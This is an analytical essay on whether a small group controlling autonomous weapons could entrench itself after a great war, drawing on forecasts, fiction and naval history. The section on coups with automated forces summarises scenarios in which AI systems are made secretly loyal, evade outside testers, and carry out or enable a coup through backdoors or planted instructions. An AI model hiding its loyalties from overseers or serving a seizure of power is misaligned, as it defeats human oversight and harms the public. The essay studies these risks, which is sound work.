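# Military power after a great war, and whether control of autonomous weapons could keep a small group in power

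## What the question asks

Suppose a war among the leading powers destroys most of their armed forces. One surviving state, or one commander inside it, holds most of the autonomous weapons that still work, which are drones, vehicles and ships that find and attack targets without a crew or remote operator. Could anyone then remove that person or group from power?

Earlier rulers depended on soldiers to fight and officers to pass on orders, and either could refuse or change sides. Weapons that need few soldiers weaken that dependence, and a great war might also remove the foreign rivals who would otherwise intervene. Few writers have studied these two effects together. One of the closest treatments is a remark in *Great power conflict*, a long profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It suggests that an authoritarian state or alliance that won such a war might use its influence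 and digital surveillance to entrench itself worldwide, but it does not explain what would keep the victor's own generals obedient.

### Autonomous, remotely piloted and AI-assisted weapons

Here, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), of a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and critics of these weapons all use variants of this definition.

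The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects its own targets. This excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, ordinary drones, and loitering munitions (explosive drones that circle and wait) when a person has already chosen what they will hit.

A person steers a remotely piloted weapon. In 2025 Russian and Ukrainian crews controlled small explosive drones through fibre-optic cables that unspooled behind them, and a pilot watched the camera picture all the way to the target. Every such attack requires the attention of one person, who can refuse to carry it out.

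With an AI-assisted weapon, software proposes targets and a person approves them. US forces currently use Maven, for example, to find possible targets in imagery and other sensor data. The person's review can become cursory. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this concern at a September hearing in Washington.

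The clearest example of a fully autonomous weapon in service in 2026 is Phalanx, an old radar-guided gun on US warships. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a sailor choosing the target, though a sailor can stop it.

But a ship's gun cannot hold a city. The weapons that matter to this question would hunt vehicles or people over a wide area, and less public information is available about them. Stanford FSI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* says they were first deployed in combat in the war in Ukraine, but does not identify the weapon or the engagement. It also describes Marker, a Russian ground robot whose software can rank targets and decide when to attack.

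Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on the subject. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If one program directs thousands of simple drones, who holds power after a war may depend more on who controls the program than on who has the drones.

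US policy does not forbid any of this. No rule requires a human to be "in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often cite one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most new autonomous weapons, it also requires a review by three senior officials before development and another before fielding. Those officials all serve under the same president and defense secretary, so the reviews guard against a careless programme much better than against a leader who wants the weapons for himself.

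### Great war, small group, entrenchment, lock-in

A great war is a war among the leading powers, large enough to change which states dominate afterwards. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom 80,000 Hours cites, required what he called a "general war" to involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and cause more than 1,000 battle deaths per million population. The definition used here has no numerical threshold because it depends on how states rank after the war. A border war between China and India that killed two thousand soldiers would be a war between great powers, but it would be far too small to qualify.

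A small group is one person, or at most a few dozen people, who can direct enough of a state's force to defeat any force everyone else in that state could field. A cabinet might qualify, but an officer corps of ten thousand would not, even if it ruled the country, because its members would need one another's continued agreement.

A ruling group is entrenched when opponents inside and outside the state can no longer remove it by the usual means, such as elections, courts, coups, revolts and invasions. A popular government that keeps winning fair elections is not entrenched, however long it lasts.

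Lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment, in which an arrangement becomes very likely to last for an extremely long time. A dictator who can't be removed for thirty years, but whose system falls apart when he dies, is entrenched but not locked in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among existential risks, meaning harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential. It uses "value lock-in" to mean the freezing of present moral and political views. That is different, because a ruling group could keep power for centuries while changing its doctrine several times.

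### Concentration among states and inside them

Concentration is how much of the total armed force a few actors hold, measured by each actor's share. The actors can be states or people within one state.

One country's military dominance over others and a small group's control within a country can each occur without the other. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in 1946 its voters gave the president's opponents control of both houses of Congress. In North Korea, one family commands the army, but that army is a small part of the world's armed force.

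The question depends on both a state's share of the world's weapons and how many of that state's weapons a small group controls. Suppose a state holds 60 percent of the world's working weapons. If a small group can direct 90 percent of them, it controls 54 percent of the world's total. If the group can direct only 10 percent of them, its share falls to 6 percent, and most of the state's forces, along with everyone else in the state, could oppose it.

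Command can also become more concentrated in peacetime, with no change in the balance among states. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027, as the deadline for the command to reach initial capability. This is ordinary military reorganization, far from personal rule. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, and its commander would answer to civilians who can dismiss him. However, according to the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

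### Four conditions for entrenchment

For a small group to entrench itself after a great war, four things have to hold together:

1. A few of the survivors hold most of the world's armed force.
2. Few people command that force.
3. Its holders keep up the stock, meaning the usable weapons they have at a given time, as distinct from what they can produce.
4. Neither rivals abroad nor subjects at home can undo the result.

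The sections below examine the four conditions in turn. Because all four must hold, the combined chance is lower than the chance of any single one. If each had an even chance of holding once the ones above it did, the combined chance would be one in sixteen. The even odds are only an illustration, and the true odds for each condition could be much higher or lower.

The conditions also affect one another. A force that needs few soldiers has fewer people who might mutiny, so a narrow command may make a revolt less likely to succeed. But drones wear out and are destroyed in war, and replacing them takes factories, which need workers unless machines run those too. A ruler who no longer depends on infantry could therefore depend on mechanics and chipmakers instead. Much of the disagreement about this subject is probably about how far automation would extend beyond the weapons.

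### How likely a great war is

The best-known estimate comes from an 80,000 Hours profile, which puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. The profile is undated, but its calculations start from 2023 and use forecasts from March and June of that year. A footnote defines such a war as any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. According to the same footnote, a third world war is much less likely.

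The estimate is based on the past 500 years, which had about two great power wars per century, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is 1 − 0.98⁷⁷, or just under 80 percent. Seven studies that Levy compared average only 1.5 such wars per century, which would lower the estimate to about 69 percent.

Both sums assume that the danger never changes, and there are serious arguments that it has fallen since 1945: nuclear deterrence, more democracies, more trade, more international institutions. The long peace is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even at a steady 2 percent a year, eighty years without a great power war would happen about one time in five. After an adjustment for the possible decline, the profile's author gets a 45 percent chance of a war on the scale of a third world war by 2100, and gives 22 percent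 as the matching figure for 2050. (A constant yearly risk works out nearer 19.)

Newer forecasts come from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. About 3,300 people have contributed to the Metaculus question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and AlyssaStevens (2021) helped set up a narrower one, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Atlantic Council's late 2025 survey of 447 experts from 72 countries.

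| Source | Event | Date of figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | War with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and a great power on each side, before 2050 | 2023 | about 30% |
| Metaculus | More than 10 million deaths, in a war involving over 30% of world GDP or over half the world's people, before 2050 | June 2026 | 25% |
| Metaculus | The same | September 2026 | 22% |
| AlyssaStevens | US–Russia war before 2050 | November 2025 | 13.5% |
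| Aylward and colleagues | World war, as a multifront conflict among great powers, within ten years | Late 2025 | over 40% of respondents expect it |

The survey result, which looks like the most alarming line, is a share of respondents rather than a probability. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* gives the exact split as 41.2 percent yes and 58.8 percent no. The average probability across the group could be well under 40 percent or well over it. About half the respondents were American. Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* found almost the same share, 40 percent, the year before, so expert opinion at least seems steady.

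Polls of the general public show even higher figures for a shorter period. The Cyprus Mail column *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) cites surveys in which 46 percent of Americans, 43 percent of British and French people and 40 percent of Germans thought a world war within five years quite likely. The columnist calls such fears premature.

The Metaculus question on world war comes closest to a great war as defined above, and its forecast has changed little, from 20 percent in March 2023 to between 22 and 25 percent in 2026. A fair reading is roughly a one-in-five chance before 2050. The one-in-three estimate is a poor substitute, because most wars stay small. In the dataset that 80,000 Hours uses, of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle. The average is 334,000 because of a few enormous wars, including the Second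 World War, which alone killed nearly 17 million in battle.

None of these forecasts covers the balance of military power among the survivors. A war that killed ten million people could end in a stalemate with both sides still armed, or in a nuclear exchange that left nobody with working factories. The chance of a great war that also leaves one state or commander holding most of the autonomous weapons must be lower than one in five, and how much lower depends on how such a war would end.

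## Scenarios of armed control after a great war

Writers described how a great war might end long before anyone had built an autonomous weapon. In the older scenarios the decisive weapon is an aircraft, radioactive dust or the atomic bomb, and in the recent ones it is a force of robots and drones. None of these scenarios is a forecast with a stated probability. They are useful here because most of the writers had to decide who holds the weapon, how they got it, and what ends their control.

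The hope that overwhelming force could keep the peace is older still. In *Book excerpt*, Latiff (2022) quotes the hero of Stanley Waterloo's 1898 novel *Armageddon*, who wants the "controlling nations" to have so much destructive power that nobody would question it.

### Airmen and radioactive dust

In *The Shape of Things to Come*, H. G. Wells (1933) imagined a history in which war and then decades of decay leave governments barely functioning. By 1965 the surviving aeroplane and shipping operators have formed a union. At a conference in Basra they take over every airfield in the world without compensation, order all aircraft to register with them, and set up an air police to drive unregistered aircraft out of the sky. The police start with about 3,000 aeroplanes, a hundred patrol ships and 25,000 men. Much larger forces fought in earlier wars, but this is by far the strongest one left after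 the collapse.

In Wells's scenario, the airmen don't have to defeat a government to gain control. At Basra, a Soviet commissar threatens to report the Russian aviators to Moscow. One aviator reminds the commissar that he flew in with their squadron and asks how he plans to get home. Russia is so short of machines and aviators that the new authority grows for nearly ten years without a general conflict.

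Armed opposition is feeble when it comes. A Fascist garrison in Rome, claiming to be the government of Italy, seizes an aeroplane factory near Turin and a small airfield at Ostia. The air police drop a gas that knocks people out for about thirty-six hours. At Ostia it knocks out some three thousand Blackshirts, along with the Pope and the King of Italy, and the police take the garrison's three new aircraft. One priest dies when a gas container hits him on the head.

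In Wells's story, the airmen's rule ends slowly. A second, harsher generation of rulers, the Air Dictatorship, governs for nearly forty years before its subordinates begin sending orders back as unsuitable. The education service circulates an argument against unquestioning obedience. The departments that run food, housing and transport deal directly with one another and ignore the ruling council. When the council calls a conference to assert its authority, an official explains that a supreme government has nothing left to do, and the council retires with mankind's thanks.

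It is hard to believe that rulers who still command the world's only serious armed force would leave quietly. The book's imaginary historian plainly approves of them, which makes it easier for the story to have them do so. But the weakness that brings them down is realistic. They could not run the world without millions of people who were able to stop cooperating, and machines that obey one person might remove that weakness.

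Robert Heinlein's short story "Solution Unsatisfactory" describes a much shorter path to power. He wrote it in December 1940, a year before the United States entered the Second World War, and published it under a pseudonym the following May, according to the Heinlein Archive's *Solution Unsatisfactory* entry. The story's central figure is Clyde Manning, a congressman and army colonel who runs a secret weapons programme that produces a radioactive dust able to kill everyone in a city. British bombers scatter the dust over Berlin, and Germany surrenders.

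Manning then persuades the president that other countries will soon make the dust too. The two bypass Congress and order every other state to disarm and hand over its long-range aircraft. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's renamed Soviet Union, has already made its own dust and attacks. It loses in four days, after 800,000 people have died in Manhattan.

Manning becomes head for life of a Peace Patrol, the only organization with the dust and the aircraft to deliver it. In 1951 the president dies in a plane crash, and his successor demands Manning's resignation. Patrol aircraft loaded with dust appear over Washington while the two men argue. Manning is ready to die with the city, so he wins the argument and becomes dictator of the world. Heinlein leaves the ending open. Manning has a weak heart, and the narrator doubts that the Patrol will stay trustworthy after he dies.

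Of all these scenarios, Heinlein's is the closest to a small group entrenching itself after a great war, because the same weapon first creates a worldwide monopoly of force and then leads to personal rule. Heinlein saw that pilots might refuse to poison their own capital, so Manning's Patrol recruits from every nation, never posts a pilot over his own country, and forbids him to go home during his service. The final standoff depends on the president believing that those crews will obey.

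### Russell and Orwell after Hiroshima

The philosopher Bertrand Russell started writing about the atomic bomb within three days of the attack on Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) calls only hesitantly for a world government backed by American bombs. He preferred an international authority that would control all uranium and every bomb, with troops to guard them, but he called this Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it.

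Failing that, he thought the United States could use its temporary lead to disarm every country that would not join it in a close alliance, though this might require one or two short wars. He feared that Washington would be too scrupulous to try, so his remaining hope was that "some one Power" would come out of the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony" over everyone else. He did not set an end to that hegemony or discuss who inside the victorious country would command the bombs.

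This last hope fits badly with what he had written a few paragraphs earlier. He expected that if both sides used atomic bombs, the war would wipe out all large cities, laboratories and centres of government. The survivors would live in small farming communities, without the resources or skill to make another bomb. No such community could rule the globe, so the dominant power he described could emerge only if the war were one-sided or came before both sides had many bombs.

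Russell expected the American lead to last a few years, and it lasted four. His own position kept changing during that time. In a letter listed by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, written two weeks after the article appeared, he said that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. In 1946 five American periodicals refused his essay "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it, according to *Record Detail for 121383* in BRACERS, the catalogue of his papers.

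By December 1947 he was telling a London audience that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all human, animal and vegetable life, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. On that view, a world authority had to be set up before the war, because nobody would be left to do it afterwards.

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell expected two or three super-states rather than a single winner, each under a "self-elected oligarchy". He thought that only three or four countries could afford to make the bomb, and that expensive weapons favour despots. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the super-states to agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another and to keep it for threatening people who could not hit back. He could imagine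 only slow demographic change upsetting this balance.

In Orwell's scenario, rival powers survive, but the oligarchs are safe because a stalemate prevents invasion. A small group could therefore become entrenched at home even if a great war did not destroy every other power.

Orwell's analysis was weakest on the internal politics of the super-states. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) notes that he never asked what happens when one of them collapses. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its nuclear arsenal intact and no foreign army on its soil. The bomb had protected the state from conquest but did very little to protect the ruling party from its own officials and republics.

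### Coups with automated forces

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes a short story about Dr. Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government combines all its leading AI work into one programme and appoints Reeves to run it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing what the Pentagon will do with the technology, he then has them make every later system secretly loyal to him.

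Outside testers find nothing wrong, and the armed forces receive drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. The story ends there, but elsewhere Forethought suggests that leaders of such a coup might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future.

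No great war has taken place when Reeves acts. Forethought argues that war matters earlier, when a military is choosing which systems to put into service. War or the threat of it "could lead to rushed military deployments", and commanders who believe their country's survival is at stake may accept systems that nobody has checked properly. In one example, officials buy robot soldiers during tensions with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first.

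The claim is modest and probably right. It explains how weapons with a dangerous command structure could enter service during a war, but not who would control them afterward.

Forethought also reverses the order of Heinlein's two steps. In its scenario, a coup takes place in the country that leads in AI, and rapid technical progress then gives that country dominance over all others. Neither step requires a war.

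*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is briefer and covers more possible culprits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an automated military could fall to political subversion, a hidden backdoor, instructions planted by insiders, or a cyberattack. The culprits might be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the force, or leaders already in office. Unlike other attacks, they note, a cyberattack can leave the attacker in command of the weapons. After a great war, this could let a defeated state turn the victor's weapons against the victor, although the paper does not discuss that case.

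They also think a company at the technical frontier might build its own army. They calculate that one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. However, they count a box of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres as 16 cubic centimetres, when it is 32. Ten billion drones would therefore need about 320,000 cubic metres, more than the hangar's 260,000 or so. Two hangars would hold them, but making ten billion drones would be harder than storing them, and much harder still in a country that had just lost its factories.

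Both of these recent accounts explain very well how a few people could command a large automated force, but their scenarios need an economy in which AI is multiplying research and industrial output while somebody seizes power. A great war might destroy the chip plants, power stations and data centres on which that growth depends.

### Five routes to control

The scenarios suggest five routes by which a few people, or one state, could gain control after a great war. No published version of these routes combines a completed great war with autonomous weapons, so that combination is an inference in every case. The table lists the nearest source for each route and what the route assumes about the world after the war.

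| Route | Nearest published source | Surviving industry | Surviving rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wartime leader keeps emergency command | Heinlein, in fiction; Forethought on heads of state, without a great war | Enough to run the state and its forces | Threatening enough to justify the emergency, too weak to invade |
| A victorious state dominates the rest | Russell; Heinlein, in fiction | The victor's mostly intact, everyone else's ruined | None that can rearm quickly |
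| A commander holds a surviving stock in a broken country | Wells, in fiction and with crewed aircraft | Little or none nearby | None within reach |
| Rival commanders divide the stocks | Orwell for states; an inference for commanders | About equal among them | Several, none able to beat the others |
| A supplier controls the software | Forethought; MacAskill and Moorhouse; both without a great war | Data centres, chips and working networks | No other supplier of comparable systems |

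A wartime leader might gain direct command of the automated forces because the usual chain of approval is too slow, and then never give it back. Forethought describes heads of state using emergency powers to deploy AI with little oversight. Its examples are pandemics, natural disasters and political instability, but the idea extends easily to war.

Victory removes the leader's reason for the emergency. Manning solves this by treating the weapon itself as the emergency, arguing that somebody has to patrol the world as long as anyone could make the dust. A victorious president could say the same about hidden drone factories, and it would be difficult to prove him wrong.

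For one state to dominate the rest, the damage has to be very uneven. The United States came close to such dominance in 1945, when its factories were untouched and much of Europe and Japan lay in ruins. A war in which both sides bomb each other's industry could easily leave no state dominant. Even if one government did dominate the world, a small group would control that government only if the first or last route also occurred.

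The lone commander is easiest to imagine in a country whose government has collapsed. He might have two thousand working attack drones in a depot, with nobody nearby able to match them. The Rome garrison in Wells's book was in roughly this position, except that its aircraft needed pilots. It was sensible to take a factory early, because a stock of weapons can only shrink without one. It still lost, because an outside force had better equipment and a reason to intervene.

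Wells's airmen also began with surviving aircraft in a broken world, and they succeeded because they held the airfields and filling stations. So a commander with a depot probably needs to control mechanics, spare parts and power supplies, and to have neighbours who are too weak or too busy to interfere.

Several such commanders might settle into a truce like the one Orwell imagined between super-states, but it would probably be less stable. His super-states hold back because each can kill millions of people in seconds. Drones can make small attacks, so a commander could raid a neighbour's depot without risking his own destruction, and every raid would change the balance of power. The first commander to restart a factory might soon overpower the others.

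The supplier's route requires the most after a war, although wartime could be the best time to prepare it. A government in a hurry may put all its AI work in one place and buy from whoever is ready, which would give Reeves the position he needs. He wouldn't have to control every machine. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

Once the war has damaged the networks, however, Reeves may be unable to reach the weapons. Russell expected an atomic war to cut communications everywhere. A hidden loyalty already installed in a drone would survive that, but Reeves would still need a way to send it orders. He would also be unable to control enemy weapons that ran on somebody else's software.

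These assumptions conflict, so the five routes should not be treated as separate chances and added up. If a war ruins industry on all sides, the supplier has no data centres and no state can dominate the world for long. Local commanders with depots might then be the strongest people left. If one state's industry survives, that state can hunt down the commanders in the ruined countries, as the air police did at Ostia, and the danger then comes from whoever directs its forces.

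Even after a devastating war, a few survivors could hold most of the remaining armed force, which is the first condition for entrenchment. If only 5,000 combat drones still worked worldwide, someone with 3,000 would hold 60 percent of them, even though a large modern army could have destroyed that force before the war. But a force that small might keep its advantage only until another survivor rebuilt a production line.

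The more serious danger is probably a combination, in which one state wins with its factories intact and either its wartime leader or the supplier who controls its military software keeps command. In Heinlein's story, the leader does. No published scenario covered here has the supplier keeping command after such a victory, though Reeves would be an example if his robots had surrounded the White House after an American victory, when no foreign power could still threaten him.

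## How military power is distributed after great wars

The worst outcomes of a great war begin with one state far ahead of all the others. Great wars have produced such a state several times since 1494, and the older leads all disappeared within decades as other countries recovered or caught up. Scholars of war call this spread of power deconcentration. A victorious ruler who hoped to entrench himself would have to prevent deconcentration or finish entrenching himself before it happened.

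### A measure of concentration

Two countries are easy to compare by dividing one's share of military power by the other's. With three or more, it is harder to measure how concentrated power is. It isn't obvious, for example, whether shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent are more concentrated than shares of 70, 15 and 15 percent.

Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, chose an index for this purpose. They wanted to compare the major powers at different dates between 1816 and 1965, when there were sometimes five of them and sometimes eight, so they needed a score with the same range for any number of powers. They took the standard deviation of the shares and divided it by the largest standard deviation possible with that many powers. This simplifies to

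C = √[(Σp² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

where p is each power's share and N is the number of powers. The index is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one power holds everything. IFs, a computer model for long-range forecasts, still uses this formula for the great powers.

Suppose that after a war five powers hold 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the world's armed force. The squared shares add up to 0.32. Subtracting 1/5 and dividing by 4/5 gives 0.15, and the square root, about 0.39, is the concentration index. Twenty years later the rivals have recovered, and the shares are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The squares now add up to 0.225, and the index is about 0.18. It has fallen by more than half, although the same country may still have the largest share.

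The score depends heavily on which states count as powers, which is awkward after a war that ruins some of them. If three of the five powers lose all their weapons and the other two hold 60 and 40 percent of what remains, the score is 0.63. If an analyst then drops the three ruined states from the list, the score falls to 0.20, although no weapons have changed hands.

The index can also be higher in the less dangerous of two worlds. If two hostile powers each have half the weapons and three others have none, the index is 0.61. If one power has 65 percent and four others have 8.75 percent each, the index is only 0.56, even though the leading power's ruler is in a much better position to dominate everyone else. The leader's own share is therefore worth reporting alongside the index. Neither number shows who gives the orders inside the leading state.

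### Naval power since 1494

The longest record of concentrated military power is for navies. In 1978 the political scientist George Modelski proposed that world politics since about 1500 had moved in "long cycles" of roughly a century. In each cycle, a global war leaves one state dominant at sea, its rivals gradually catch up, and another global war follows. William Thompson and Karen Rasler later developed the theory and tested parts of it.

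Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, count a state as a "global power" if it has at least 10 percent of the world's naval capability and operates beyond its own neighbourhood. A state with at least half of that capability is a "world power", and only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have qualified.

The measure of naval power changes with technology. Until 1654 it is based on state-owned, armed sailing ships that could cross an ocean. It then shifts to ships of the line, with the minimum number of guns needed to qualify rising over time, and later to naval spending and battleships. From 1946 it is based on heavy aircraft carriers, with nuclear attack submarines and nuclear warheads at sea added after 1960.

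Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* lists the years in which one navy had more than half the world total, by Thompson's figures. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (Mandle, 2025) puts the United States' share at 61.3 percent in 1945, the end of the series.

| Global war | Leading navy afterwards | Years above half |
|---|---|---|
| Italian and Indian Ocean Wars, 1494–1516 | Portugal | 1502–44, without a break |
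| Dutch-Spanish Wars, 1580–1608 | Netherlands | 20 scattered years from 1608 to 1642 |
| Wars of the Grand Alliance, 1688–1713 | Britain | 1719–23 |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Britain | 35 years from 1809 to 1890, most of them before 1835 |
| World Wars I and II, 1914–45 | United States | From 1944 |

These leads varied widely. Britain's first lasted five years and began six years after the war ended. Portugal had the longest unbroken lead, but its great fleet did not give it lasting safety from neighboring Spain. Portugal's share had been below half for 36 years when Spain seized the country in 1580.

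Rasler and Thompson trace the decline of leading navies to the economies that paid for them. A country that pioneers new industries earns large profits while nobody else has them. Other countries then copy the technology, and the industries themselves bring diminishing returns. Firms at home keep investing in what still makes money, so the next wave of innovation often starts elsewhere. Resources can also give out, and some maritime states literally ran out of sailors. (A fleet without crews would at least escape that limit.)

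They treat two better-known explanations as secondary: that the leader spends too much on policing the world, and that it takes on more commitments than it can sustain. In their view, a country becomes overcommitted because it is already declining, and the burden then worsens the decline. Victory also brought debt. In an earlier study that Goldstein describes, Rasler and Thompson found that cheap credit helped the winners beat countries with more people and bigger economies, but left the winners with permanently higher debt.

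The main challenger has never won one of these wars. But the leading power has lost its place twice, both times to an ally. Britain replaced the Dutch, and the United States later replaced Britain. A victor may therefore be more likely to lose its lead to an ally whose factories and fleet grew during the war than to the enemy it defeated.

States have often tolerated a dominant navy. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the strongest power were frequent within Europe but much rarer in the global maritime system, where greater concentration of power was associated with fewer and smaller coalitions. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than their rivals' territory. Autonomous weapons that could occupy cities would make their owner look much more like a land power, and frightened neighbours would probably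 form a coalition against it if they still could.

No state dominated Europe for long, according to Rasler and Thompson, because a sea power to the west and a land power to the east brought in resources from outside the continent. They present this as an unusual feature of European geography and contrast it with eastern Asia. It would offer little protection against domination after a war that had ruined those two powers as well.

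The theory has serious problems. It rests on five wars, and the last of its cycles is still running. The wars are also chosen partly by their results, since Rasler and Thompson say they call a conflict a global war only if it leads to "a new phase of significant reconcentration". Power therefore concentrates after global wars by definition, and the theory leaves out any great war that left all sides exhausted.

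*War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration* (1988) replied to this criticism by measuring how a longer list of candidate wars affected concentration over nearly 500 years. This is a better test than picking the wars first, though it still includes only a small number of very large wars.

Scholars also disagree about the list. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who looked at land warfare and economic dominance, named three wars: the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 and the wars of 1792–1815 and 1914–45. The Thirty Years' War killed a large part of Germany's population but is not on Modelski's list.

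The figures depend on how a warship is defined. Mandle notes that for 1865, Modelski and Thompson's data give Britain 58 percent of the world's naval power, while a newer dataset based on tonnage gives it 28.5 percent. Thompson's earlier list doesn't include 1865 among the years with a share above half. In response to the statistical criticisms, *War cycles* suggests speaking of "tendencies" or "waves" instead of cycles. According to Goldstein, only a minority of political scientists supported the theory.

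The regular hundred-year rhythm is the weakest part of the theory, but the argument here relies only on the fact that four naval leads all eroded under very different conditions. Rasler and Thompson put the next possible period of intense conflict at roughly 2030 to 2050, but warn that the future is open. China looks like the obvious challenger. Mandle found that its power was growing faster than Germany's did before 1914, but doubted that it would come close to American levels in the coming decades.

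### How defeated powers recover

Countries that lose major wars can recover faster than the slow turnover of leading navies suggests. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, studied 32 cases of countries that had won, lost or stayed neutral in such wars. They measured power by national output and compared each country's output after the war with the level its earlier growth would have predicted. Winners and neutrals ended up close to the predicted level. Losers fell well below it but returned to it within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

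West Germany and Japan, for example, had two of the world's largest economies by the late 1960s, though their cities had been in ruins in 1945.

Later research supports the finding for rich countries. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) studied the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries that fought regained their lost population, but economic recovery varied, and the most developed countries recovered from immense destruction. *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* tested the idea that defeat helps recovery by removing old political structures and interest groups. It found that economic destruction sped up recovery, but that political destruction explained nothing further.

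Poorer states may do worse. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* draws on nineteenth-century Latin America, where wars were frequent but every state survived. Victory tended to strengthen the state, while defeated societies lost faith in their wartime leaders and dismantled what those leaders had built.

Even among rich countries, economic output is a poor guide to military power. By 1965 West Germany's economy had recovered, but the country had no nuclear weapons and its army served under allied command. The gap between economic and military recovery was shorter after the First World War. The victors limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers in 1919, but it conquered Poland twenty years later.

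The bigger limit of the phoenix factor as evidence is that the winners mostly let the losers recover. After 1945 the United States paid for part of the recovery because it wanted trading partners and allies against the Soviet Union. A ruler who wanted to keep his monopoly of force would bomb every new engine plant. The phoenix factor is therefore a fair guide only to how long a lead lasts when the winner leaves the losers alone, which is perhaps twenty years.

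### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In 1945 the United States had undamaged factories, the largest navy and the only atomic bombs. The next four years are the best test of whether such a lead turns into lasting control.

Most of the American army went home almost at once after the Second World War. About 12 million Americans were in uniform in mid-1945 and fewer than 2 million two years later. Voters and troops both wanted this. In January 1946 thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila because the army was taking too long to ship them home. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but it kept enough soldiers to hold the half of Europe they already occupied.

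The American share of naval power rose during this period, from 61.3 percent to 71.8 percent in 1949, by Mandle's figures. Part of the rise may come from the change in what the series counts, since very few other navies had heavy carriers. A country's share can also rise while its forces shrink, if other countries' forces shrink faster. The United States could not have occupied Russia with carriers alone, however many it had.

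The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, all stored as parts that took specialists days to assemble. Only a few dozen bombers could carry them. Despite the bombs, Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

The US military doubted that the atomic bomb would be decisive. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, but did not expect the government to surrender and thought the Red Army could still advance into western Europe. Lasting control would have required a ground occupation, and the United States no longer had an army large enough for one.

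American leaders also didn't want to try. They offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, and they ruled out a surprise attack because they believed their country did not do such things. A civilian commission held the bombs, and President Truman refused in 1948 to transfer them to the armed forces. Truman himself had to stand for election that November. The few people who could order an atomic attack were therefore far from entrenched in power.

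It is unclear how much the United States held back during its nuclear monopoly out of principle and how much because it had so few bombs. Scarcity does not seem to have been the whole reason, since by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads, roughly ten times the Soviet number, and still did not attack. By then, however, the Soviet Union could have destroyed much of western Europe in return.

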